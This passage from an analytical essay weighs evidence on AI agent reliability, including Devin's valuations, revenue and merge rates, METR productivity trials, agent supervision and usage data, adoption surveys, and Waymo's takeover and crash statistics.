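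### When the money ran ahead

Cognition had raised a $21 million round by the time of Devin's launch. It was valued at $4 billion in March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding startup Cognition raises $400M+ at $10.2B valuation* (2025). The company has since announced four more rounds, including one in September 2026 at a $48 billion valuation, which Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) confirms.

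| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $4 billion | about $17 million (estimate) | over 200 |
| September 2025 | $10.2 billion | at least $146 million (estimate) | at most 70 |
| May 2026 | $26 billion | $492 million | 53 |
| September 2026 | $48 billion | almost $900 million | about 53 |
| December 2026 | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion | at most 56 |

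The first estimate assumes that recurring revenue grew at a steady percentage rate between the two figures Cognition published, $1 million in September 2024 and $73 million in June 2025. The second doubles the $73 million because Cognition reported that buying Windsurf, another coding startup, in July 2025 had more than doubled its recurring revenue.

Whether these signals ran ahead of Devin's performance depends on the level of performance they imply. If they imply that programmers will accept most of Devin's work after checking it, the launch claim and the $4 billion valuation both ran ahead. The valuation came two months after Answer.AI reported that Devin had succeeded at 3 of 20 tasks. Performance caught up during 2025, when the merge rate was above 60% according to both Cognition's figures and those of Pinna and colleagues. The lag was between one and two years.

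A stronger version of the claim is that a company can give Devin a job and leave it alone. Performance does not yet support that. Success in all three attempts on only 11% of office tasks is far too low, and Cognition recommended human review at the end of 2025. Better evidence on repeated coding tasks might show a smaller gap, but a merge rate of about 70% still means a lot of rejected work.

The investors of March 2025 still did well, because the company's valuation has risen almost twentyfold since then, although new shares have diluted their stakes. Husain and colleagues concluded that company valuations have "minimal relationship to real-world utility", which was a reasonable description of Devin in January 2025. But expecting the company to fail because of Devin's 3-in-20 success rate would have been as big a mistake as taking the $4 billion valuation as proof that Devin worked.

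The latest valuations add very little to what the revenue already showed. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple* that valuation and revenue had grown at almost the same rate between May and September. That was still roughly true in December, when the valuation was three times its May level and revenue was about 2.8 times its May level. Revenue has its own weaknesses as evidence of reliability, but a forecaster who has already taken it into account should barely change their estimate because of the $78 billion valuation.

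### Who made Devin better

Part of Cognition's revenue growth came from buying Windsurf, so not all of it can be credited to improvements in Devin. Cognition's revenue rose from $73 million to $492 million in eleven months, a 6.7-fold increase. Measured from the two companies' combined starting revenue of at least $146 million, the increase is at most 3.4-fold. Press reports can mix growth from the purchase with other growth. The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* (2026) describes a 13-fold increase in 12 months, from $37 million to $492 million, but the first figure dates from before the purchase and the second from after it.

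Better models from other companies probably account for much of the improvement in Devin itself. Cognition's staff have described several occasions when a new model made a large difference:

- In September 2024, replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 models in parts of a simplified Devin raised its score on the private benchmark significantly.
- In late 2024, use of Devin inside Cognition tripled after the company adopted Claude 3.6 Sonnet, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. Alberti, whose team trains and tests Devin's models, calls this the first real jump.
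- In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised Devin's scores on complete tasks by 12%, as Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported.

Anthropic sells the Claude models and Cognition gets early access to new ones, so both companies have reasons to be generous. The CoworkerBench results are more independent. Replacing Opus 5.5 with Cognition's own SWE-2, while leaving the rest of Devin unchanged, cut the success rate from 35.0% to 10.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to SWE-2, which Cognition built for coding, but it shows how much an agent's performance can depend on its model.

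The contribution of Cognition's other software is harder to measure. Barres and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 in a plain agent of their own, which succeeded on about 20% of tasks at the model's lowest reasoning effort and 47% at its highest. Devin used an intermediate setting and scored between those two results, so the test doesn't clearly show whether its software helped or hurt. Cognition's own data are more favourable but less independent. In 2024, the version of Devin it sold to customers, which used models trained further on Cognition's data, beat the simplified version with o1 on the private benchmark.

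Customers may also value things that none of these tests measure, such as security controls, lower prices and help with installation. A forecaster who has already accounted for a new Claude or GPT model should not count its improvement to Devin's reliability a second time.

### Hidden workers and alleged deception

Customers could see when Devin failed. Trying a product is much less informative when people secretly do the agent's work, because the results may still be excellent. Nate's shoppers, for example, could receive the right shoes whether software or a contractor in the Philippines had placed the order.

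Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders, is a similar case, but one that led to regulatory action. In a settled order of January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the company had misled investors about its product, Presto Voice. For a time, the systems Presto had installed used another company's speech recognition. Presto later claimed that its own version eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders required human intervention. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the SEC did not fine it.

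| Company | What the authorities did | How far the case is proved |
|---|---|---|
| Nate | Prosecutors charged its founder with fraud | Allegations, to which he has pleaded not guilty |
| Presto Automation | The SEC issued findings in a settled order | A regulator's findings, with no admission and no trial |
| Air AI | The FTC filed a complaint, then settled | Allegations that no court tested at trial |

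A forecaster can think it very likely that all three companies misled people and still keep these distinctions. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of fighting a case, and a criminal charge is one side's account. The distinctions matter most when counting cases to estimate how common deception is, because counting charges along with convictions overstates how much deception has been proved.

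Many honest companies have staff who take over difficult requests, and they tell their customers so. Human help becomes deceptive when a company reports the combined result as the work of software. The question about human help should therefore cover everyone who might have worked on the task, including contractors and the supplier's own staff. A restaurant could truthfully report that its employees rarely stepped in, even if workers in another country entered most of the orders.

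A buyer can also test for hidden workers. Sending a thousand requests at once at three in the morning should slow a human team far more than software. The buyer can also compare the agent's price with the cost of having a person do the task, although a startup with plenty of venture money could subsidise human work for a long time. Complete logs that show the time of every action are harder to fake than a demonstration.

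### The trouble with famous cases

Devin and Nate are easy to remember, so neither is a good guide to the typical agent startup. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 startups launch agents with claims their products cannot yet meet. Ten eventually catch up and become famous, five are accused of deception, and the other 85 fade away with little notice. Someone who knows only the 15 famous cases will conclude that two in three exaggerated claims come true, when only one in ten does. If they mostly read about court cases, they will think deception is normal, even though only 5% of the companies are even accused of it.

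There is also more data on successful products. Researchers could study thousands of Devin's pull requests because many people were using it, and journalists report Cognition's revenue because the company is worth billions. An agent that lost its customers in 2024 leaves no such record. Devin's performance lagged its launch claim by one to two years, but Devin is a product that survived, and most products may never have closed the gap.

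Published tests have a similar bias. A team that had an unremarkable month with Devin had less reason than Answer.AI to write about it, and fewer people would have shared the result. Companies choose their customer stories even more selectively. In its December announcement, Cognition reports that Citi saved 30% of its spending on technology vendors and that Gap recovered millions in sales, but doesn't mention any customers who stopped using Devin.

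The remedy is to choose the cases before anyone knows how they will turn out. New Market Pitch's list of 59 agent deals from July 2025 to June 2026 would be a reasonable start. A forecaster could write down what each company claimed on the day of its deal, apply the seven questions to each claim, and check all the claims two years later, including those from companies that have closed. If six out of 60 claims had come true, the range for the true rate would be about 5% to 20%. That range is wide, but it would be a better basis for judging the next launch than more stories about Devin or Nate.

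## What revenue, adoption and deployment reports add

A customer's decision to renew after a year of using an agent is better evidence about the agent than a funding round, because the customer has usually seen it fail. An investor can profit from an agent that will only work in three years, but a shop that renews its contract for an agent that handles refunds is mostly paying for the refunds it will handle in the next year. Renewals do not prove reliability, because customers misjudge what they are getting and an unreliable agent can be worth buying.

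### Renewals and revenue

Companies announce revenue much more often than renewals, and revenue figures combine sales to new and returning customers. Suppose two startups each sell a refund agent for $100,000 a year.

| | First startup | Second startup |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in year one | 100 | 100 |
| Of those, renewed for year two | 90 | 30 |
| New customers in year two | 110 | 170 |
| Revenue in year two | $20 million | $20 million |

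Both doubled their revenue, but seven in ten of the second startup's original customers tried the agent and left. Some companies publish net revenue retention, which is this year's revenue from last year's customers divided by last year's revenue. This figure can be high even when many customers leave. If 100 customers spend the same amount last year, and this year 40 leave and the other 60 double their spending, net revenue retention is 120%. A forecaster therefore also needs to know what share of customers renewed.

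Some customers pay for agents that have already disappointed them. The research and advisory company Gartner (2025) surveyed marketing technology leaders whose companies were piloting agents or using them regularly. Of these leaders, 89% expected significant benefits and 45% thought that vendors' agents fell short of what the vendors had promised. Those shares add up to 134%, so at least 34% must have held both views. They presumably expected the agents to improve.

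Revenue can also come from resold computing. If a shop pays a startup $100 and the startup passes $60 of it to the developer of its model, the two companies together report $160 of revenue. When customers are charged by usage, a less reliable agent can also bring in more revenue. If failures are obvious and the customer tries again each time, an agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts needs about 1.4 attempts per finished task, and an agent that succeeds on 50% needs two. The less reliable agent brings in 40% more per finished task as long as the customer keeps retrying.

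Renewals are also imperfect evidence of reliability. A shop may renew an agent that makes mistakes because customers who were refunded too much never report it, or because the shop has let go of the staff who handled refunds and would find it expensive to drop the agent. Digital Terminal's *Gartner Highlights Disconnect Between AI Savings and Business Value* reports that about 80% of organisations piloting or deploying "autonomous business capabilities" had cut staff. Cuts were nearly as common where returns were modest or negative as where they were high, so a layoff is poor evidence that software can do the work.

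### What checking costs

Whether an agent that succeeds 70% of the time is worth buying depends largely on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking takes c minutes. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the average time per task is

c + (1 − p) × T.

This is less than T whenever c is less than pT. Ignoring price, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time therefore saves time if checking its work takes less than 70% of the time needed to do the task by hand. For a one-hour task, the average times are as follows.

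| Time to check | With a 70% agent | With a 90% agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 23 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 48 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 63 minutes | 51 minutes |

An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and whose work takes five minutes to check is a better buy than one that succeeds on 90% but whose work takes half an hour to check. This helps explain why programmers, who can often check code by running tests, adopted agents early.

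Checkers also miss mistakes. Suppose a ten-minute check misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure takes ten hours to put right. The average time in minutes is then

10 + (1 − p) × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 600) = 10 + 114 × (1 − p).

At 70% success this comes to 44 minutes, so the agent still saves 16 minutes per task. Without any check, every failure would cost ten hours and the average would be 600 × (1 − p), or three hours per task. Comparing the two formulas gives two thresholds:

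- Using the agent with a check beats doing the work by hand once the agent succeeds more than 56% of the time.
- Dropping the check pays only once the agent succeeds more than about 98% of the time.

A well-informed customer who buys this agent for assisted use therefore shows that its success rate is above 56%, and one who stops checking its work shows that the rate is above 98%. Agents could bring in billions of dollars from assisted use without being reliable enough to leave unsupervised, and a forecaster can learn more from one careful customer who stops checking than from many new customers who keep checking.

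The consequences of a mistake matter just as much. If a missed failure took 100 minutes to fix instead of ten hours, dropping the check would save time at a success rate of only 72%. Unattended use is therefore strong evidence of reliability only where mistakes have serious consequences.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

This arithmetic assumes that customers know how often the agent succeeds and how much time they spend on it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, which also measured the time horizons, tested that assumption in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI use.

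Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

Checking the AI's output was only part of the problem. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and it lacked their unwritten knowledge. Becker and colleagues think the AI might well have sped up work on a new project or unfamiliar code.

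Many of the programmers kept using Cursor, the main tool in the trial. Some found that working with AI took less effort, even if it took more time. That is a good reason to keep paying for a tool, so a renewal doesn't show that the tool saves time.

The 19% slowdown no longer fairly describes the effect of AI tools. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026.

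| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same programmers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR regards the later figures as unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall speedup at 6%. Adjusting for the missing tasks and people, under assumptions that deliberately favour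 a large effect, raises it to about 20%. AI probably made programmers faster by the end of 2025, and the much stronger agents released since then have probably increased the gain, but this trial can't show by how much.

Self-reports still show much larger gains than trials. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. That is a 67% cut in time, compared with 18% for the returning programmers a few months earlier. The median increase in the value of respondents' work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question, perhaps because people use AI for quick, low-value tasks. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined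 seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Customer testimonials like the one in Cognition's funding announcement deserve the same suspicion.

### How companies keep agents under control

People who build agents can see the agents' failures better than most users can. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main survey results cover the 86 systems that had reached a pilot or full production.

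| Question | Answers | Result | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many steps does the agent take before a person steps in? | 60 | At most ten in 68% of systems | 56% to 79% |
| How do you evaluate the agent? | 31 | With human judgment in 74% of systems | 57% to 86% |

The 74% in the second result includes systems that experts helped test during development, so it doesn't mean that a person approved every output in those systems. In daily use, 16 of the 20 teams interviewed had their agents follow a workflow that people had laid out in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so inside a sealed test environment. Some agents could read a company's systems but not change them. One team kept old models running because newer ones broke its agent.

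Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and events about agents, and left out projects that never reached a pilot, so their sample probably has a higher share of successes than a random sample of agent projects would. Even these relatively successful teams let their agents take few steps without supervision, which suggests that revenue from agents in 2025 came mostly from closely supervised work. However, the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and companies may well allow more steps today.

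Many teams also had no good way to measure reliability. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback and on comparing versions in live use. One team, whose agent prepares insurance approvals for doctors, finds out about some mistakes only when they lead to financial losses or delays for patients, and a company in that position can't publish an error rate.

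### What usage records show

Anthropic can observe how people use its agents instead of relying on what they remember. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users switched to fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the product 750 times did so in more than 40%.

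Anthropic interprets the increase in automatic approval with experience as a steady build-up of trust, but some of it may reflect which users stayed. If 20 of 100 new users always use automatic approval and 80 never do, and 50 of the cautious users then quit, the share using it rises from 20% to 40% although nobody has changed their habits. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have switched from approving each step to monitoring the whole job.

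The longest stretches of uninterrupted work, the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The median was 45 seconds. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be right, but Anthropic sells the models and would like customers to believe it. In the example above, it made sense to keep checking an agent until it succeeded about 98% of the time, so users who limit an agent's autonomy may be acting rationally.

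Anthropic also used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Coding agents dominate those figures because they make long series of small, reversible edits. If a refund agent looks up nine things and then makes one payment, 10% of its actions are irreversible, so the 0.8% average doesn't apply to it. The figures may also understate human involvement, because Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the result later.

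A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), tried to measure success in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude judged each session by reading its transcript.

| User's expertise in the task | Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or above | 28% to 33% | 91% to 92% |

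Neither column is an ordinary success rate, because the first leaves out good work that nobody tested and the second includes work that was only partly done. For an experienced user, the true success rate could lie almost anywhere between 30% and 90%. Anthropic also doesn't know whether people went on to use the code. Repairs to broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19% over the seven months, which is encouraging, but people were also using the agent for more writing and data analysis, which would lower that share by itself.

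### Adoption surveys

Adoption surveys seem to produce very different results, mostly because their questions differ. Gartner alone has published figures from 3% to 75%. *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations...* (Moore, 2026) gives the lowest figure. The others come from Gartner's (2025) survey of IT leaders, Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, and Gartner's (2026) survey of 1,303 people at companies with at least $50 million in revenue.

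| When | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May and June 2025 | Piloting, deploying or having deployed some form of AI agent | 75% |
| May and June 2025 | Considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents | 15% |
| January to April 2026 | Having scaled AI across several business units, or taken an "AI-first" approach | 22% |
| 2026 | Having deployed AI agents | 17% |
| October 2026 | Having met their productivity and savings goals for AI | 3% |

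The first two rows are the most useful because they come from the same 360 people. Five times as many were at least trying agents as were considering agents that work without human oversight, so a headline figure of 75% adoption mainly reflects assisted use and experiments. The last row is easy to misread as showing that AI delivers little, but a company can gain a lot from AI and still miss an ambitious goal.

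Growing budgets are weak evidence that earlier AI purchases worked. In the 2026 survey, 85% of the leaders planned to spend more on AI that year, but roughly 11% of organisations didn't know what their function had spent the year before.

Gartner also found that "high performers" reported positive returns on 81% of their AI projects. But its definition of a high performer includes dropping or redirecting projects that do badly, which raises the success rate of those that remain. TechInformed, a trade publication, points out that Gartner's public release sets no minimum for a "positive return" and doesn't show that the high performers' habits caused their results.

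### The 95% and 40% figures

MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) drew on a survey of 153 leaders, 52 interviews and more than 300 public AI projects. It found that 5% of integrated pilots were "extracting millions in value", while the vast majority had "no measurable P&L [profit and loss] impact", as quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025). This is the most quoted statistic about failed AI projects, but people usually summarise it as "95% of AI pilots fail", which is a broader claim.

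A pilot that saves $200,000 a year fits neither description. A pilot can also have no measurable effect because nobody measured it, which is common. The low performers in Gartner's 2026 survey didn't know the return on 29% of their AI projects. It is also unclear whether the 95% refers to organisations or pilots, since Virtualization Review says organisations in its own summary and pilots in the quotation. The two rates can be very different. If every company runs ten pilots and one of the ten succeeds, 90% of pilots fail even though every company has a successful one.

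The sample is also small. If the 5% came from the 52 interviews, it would represent about three organisations, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16% given sampling error alone. The research also covered generative AI in general, and MIT NANDA attributed the failures to problems with learning and integration rather than model quality. Investors still took the figure as an indictment of AI as a whole and sold shares, according to Fortune (2025). The 5% figure is reasonable evidence that few companies had made large, visible profits from generative AI by mid-2025, but it provides almost no evidence about how often an agent gets a task right.

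Gartner's best-known figure is its June 2025 prediction that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls (Gartner, 2025). The announcement includes a poll of 3,412 people at a webinar, of whom 19% said their organisations had made significant investments in agents and 42% said conservative ones. The poll was about investment, so it can't support a prediction about cancellations, and Gartner doesn't explain in the announcement where the 40% came from or what counts as a project.

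Gartner's other forecasts are a reason for caution. In the same announcement, the company predicted that 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026. The two definitions may differ, but the second forecast gives a higher share at an earlier date.

DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026), a Japanese article about a Gartner talk in August 2026, repeats the cancellation forecast in its headline. This is the same prediction a year later, so a forecaster shouldn't count it as new evidence. Reports of actual failures are more useful. Gartner (2026) found that 20% of AI projects in IT infrastructure and operations failed, and that 57% of leaders in that field had seen at least one failure. These figures are compatible, because if each project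 has a 20% chance of failing, a leader with four projects has a 59% chance of at least one failure. Agents that manage workflows were among the most frequent failures, along with systems meant to repair themselves.

Even if 40% of agent projects are cancelled, agents could still be improving quickly. A company that tries five agents and keeps the best three has cancelled 40% of its projects, and has probably managed them well. Two of Gartner's three reasons for cancellation, cost and unclear value, could apply to an agent that never makes a mistake.

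### A withdrawal and an expansion

Klarna's partial retreat from automated customer service shows how slowly a business customer can discover a problem with an AI agent. Although Klarna had full access to its own records, its chief executive did not concede that quality had suffered until fifteen months after the company announced the assistant's first results. A typical annual contract would have come up for renewal before then. Klarna also kept the assistant running while it recruited people, so an adoption survey would have counted it as a user throughout.

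Anthropic reports an example of expansion among its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is more convincing than a rise in usage because the success rate should not have doubled if staff were intervening less merely out of carelessness.

This is still a company's account of its own product, and three interventions per session is far from unattended use. The work also differed from automated refunds, because programmers can discard bad code before it reaches a customer. Success with internal programming shouldn't make a forecaster much more confident about refunds. Klarna's trouble in 2025 is also weak evidence about what newer agents can do.

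### Ranking the evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence of reliability to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pilots, or plans to spend more | Companies are interested | Pilots may never lead to regular use |
| Users' estimates of the time they save | People like the agent | METR's programmers felt faster when they were slower |
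| Revenue and number of deployments | Somebody is paying | Trials, resold computing and new customers can hide departures |
| Renewals for assisted use | The agent is worth having with a check | A 70% agent may be good enough |
| Records of falling supervision | Remaining users trust the agent more | Cautious users may have left |
| Renewals for unattended use | Errors are rare, cheap or hard to see | Outsiders rarely know which |
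| Renewed contracts for unattended use with audited, published error rates | The agent is reliable at that job | Companies with bad results won't publish them |

The order can change in particular cases. For example, two years of assisted use at a hospital that records every error would be stronger evidence than a hundred renewals by shops that don't track errors. The table omits randomised trials because they measure performance directly, and a good recent one should outweigh most of these signals.

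None of the studies above reaches the last row, but a single example that did could matter a great deal for the refund forecast. If a shop renewed its contract and published an audited error rate of 1% on real refund requests, and if repeated attempts at the same request were independent, the agent's pass^5 would be at least 0.99^5, or about 95%. An independent tester would still have to confirm the result and check for wrong payments above $500.

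## Self-driving cars: two decades of money and measured performance

Most AI agents have been on sale for less than three years, too short a time to show how early bets on them turn out. Self-driving cars have a longer record. Engineers first demonstrated them about twenty years ago, companies announced launch dates in the 2010s, and California made companies publish how often their test cars needed human help. A forecaster can therefore compare the abilities that companies' promises and investors' money implied with what the cars could do at the time.

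### Promises and results

In 2013 Nissan promised to sell self-driving cars by 2020, and in 2016 Ford promised a driverless ride service by 2021. Tesla planned to offer full self-driving by the end of 2019 and then by the end of 2020, according to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication. In early 2020 some analysts valued Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than $100 billion. In January 2021 investors valued its rival Cruise, which General Motors controlled, at $30 billion.

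Jalopnik's *$100 Billion And 10 Years Of Development Later* cites a McKinsey estimate that investors had put roughly $100 billion into self-driving cars by 2022. Cruise later closed, while Waymo's valuation rose from above $45 billion in October 2024 to $126 billion in February 2026, according to *Waymo*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

For years the main public measure of performance was miles driven per takeover. A takeover, which California calls a disengagement, happens when a test car's system switches off or the safety driver intervenes. Waymo published its own figures for 2017 and 2018, and Crowe (2021) compiled the state's figures for 2019 and 2020 in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. The later rows of the table compare crashes by driverless Waymo cars with crashes by human drivers.

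| Date | Money | Promise or forecast | Waymo's measured performance | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | | Nissan and Ford still aiming for 2020 and 2021 | 5,595 miles per takeover | Trials with safety drivers |
| 2018 | | | 11,017 miles | First paid rides near Phoenix |
| 2019 | | Tesla: full self-driving this year | 13,219 miles | About 1,500 paying users |
| 2020 | Some analysts value Waymo above $100 billion | Tesla: full self-driving this year | 29,945 miles | First public rides with nobody at the wheel |
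| 2021 | Cruise at $30 billion | | About 8,000 miles | |
| 2022 | About $100 billion bet so far | Press: decades away, or never | | A few robotaxis, mostly in sunny cities |
| 2024 | Waymo above $45 billion; Cruise loses its funding | | 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles | Under 5 million Waymo rides |
| 2025 | | | 82% fewer over 170.7 million miles | 15 million rides |
| Early 2026 | Waymo at $126 billion | Waymo: a million rides a week by the end of the year | 82% fewer over 220 million miles | Over 400,000 rides a week |
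| Late 2026 | $5 billion loan to Waymo | | 82% fewer over 270 million miles | Over 500,000 rides a week, none on freeways |

Whether the promises for 2020 failed depends on their wording. In October 2020, Waymo began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in part of the Phoenix suburbs. A forecast of "driverless rides by the end of 2020" would therefore have been right, while a forecast that ordinary buyers would own self-driving cars by then would have been wrong by years. Nissan's test cars covered only 395 miles in California in 2020, and a driver had to take over about every 99 miles.

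Waymo looks likely to miss its own target for 2026 too. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reported that it was still providing only a little over half a million rides a week in mid-November. By Sacra's count, weekly rides more than doubled during 2025, from about 200,000 to 450,000. They have grown by perhaps 10% to 20% since then.

### Why takeovers are a poor measure

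Waymo and Cruise both objected to using takeovers as a measure. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, wrote in January 2020 that it was a "myth" that they show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Waymo argued that takeovers showed nothing relevant about its system or how it compared with others.

They had good reasons. Miles per takeover depends heavily on where the cars drive, and safety drivers intervene more in crowded cities than on quiet roads. In 2021 Waymo did much more of its testing in San Francisco, and its miles per takeover fell from 29,945 to about 8,000. Its cars need not have become worse. If a car drove 40,000 miles per takeover in the suburbs and 6,000 in the city, to use invented figures, its average would fall as more of its testing moved to the city.

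| | Share of miles in the city | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | about 25,500 |
| Second year, same car | 90% | about 6,600 |
| Second year, car 20% better everywhere | 90% | about 7,900 |

The company's score falls by more than two thirds even though its car has improved on every kind of road.

The counts were also small. Waymo's figure for 2020 came from 21 takeovers, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles per takeover, allowing for chance alone. Cruise's 28,520 miles came from 27 takeovers, so the figures don't show which of the two companies did better. AutoX, in third place, had two takeovers.

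Companies reported their own takeover numbers and differed in what they counted. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that the measure also created an "odd incentive", because safety drivers under pressure to keep the rate low might hesitate to switch the system on in difficult traffic. A takeover also does not show that the car would have crashed if the driver had not intervened.

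Waymo and Cruise both criticised the measure but also used it to promote their cars. In early 2019, a year before it dismissed the measure, Waymo presented its falling takeover rate as a sign that its cars were improving. Cruise publicised its own figure of 28,520 miles per takeover a year after Vogt's criticism. Very large differences probably did reflect differences in performance, since routes alone are unlikely to explain why Apple's cars averaged 145 miles per takeover in 2020 and Waymo's nearly 30,000. But the measure could not show which of the leaders was ahead, or whether either was safe without a driver.

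### Counting crashes instead

Crash rates over driverless miles are a better measure because they count the harm itself, with no safety driver there to prevent it. They can also be compared with human drivers' crash rates. But serious crashes are rare. *From the road* (Waymo, 2026) reports that over 220 million miles, Waymo's cars had 47 fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. Those two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 50 such crashes, or one every 4.4 million miles. Waymo drove only 1.2 million miles in California in 2018, too few for a crash rate to show much at the time.

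The same figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99% because of chance alone. In Atlanta, Waymo reports no serious crashes over a distance in which average human drivers would be expected to have 1.2, but those drivers would also have about a 30% chance of having none.

Injury crashes of all kinds are common enough to allow a firmer conclusion. In September 2026, Waymo reported 841 fewer of them over 270 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,026.

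These are the company's own calculations. The main outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. It puts the reduction at 68% for crashes that a person would typically report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars in new territory, summarises an insurance-claims study by researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analysed data that California's utilities regulator collects from Waymo.

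| Evidence | Miles | Result | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety reports | 270 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer serious ones | The company's own |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes | Outside researchers, using crash reports that companies file |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims | An insurer working with Waymo |
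| California filings, third quarter of 2026 | 33.3 million | 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting any contact | Waymo's reports to a regulator, with no human comparison |

The IIHS result for injuries is very close to Waymo's, which is a good reason to trust the company's larger dataset. But the IIHS study covers less than a fifth as many miles, and Carrier Management (2026) reports that it includes only 64 driverless Waymo crashes. With that few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%, before counting any uncertainty about the human rate. The researchers also had to read crash descriptions to judge which crashes people would have reported to the police. In its abstract, *Rise of the machines* calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available.

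Most of the service figures also come from Waymo, including the 15 million rides in 2025 that it announced in *Accelerating our global growth*. The exception is California, where the company's filings show 1.53 million rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week.

### Early money and late despair

Investors were right that driverless cars would work but wrong about when. If the valuations of 2020 and 2021 implied that people in several cities would soon use robotaxis routinely, the cars took about four or five years to reach that point. Tesla took longer, but by December 2026 it had a real driverless service that was growing quickly in Texas and Florida, according to *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

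The pessimists of 2022 made the opposite mistake. The Bloomberg article that Jalopnik quotes described an emerging consensus that robotaxis might be decades away or never arrive. Anthony Levandowski, an industry pioneer, guessed that the companies' combined revenue was "more like zero". Three years later, Waymo was giving 15 million rides a year.

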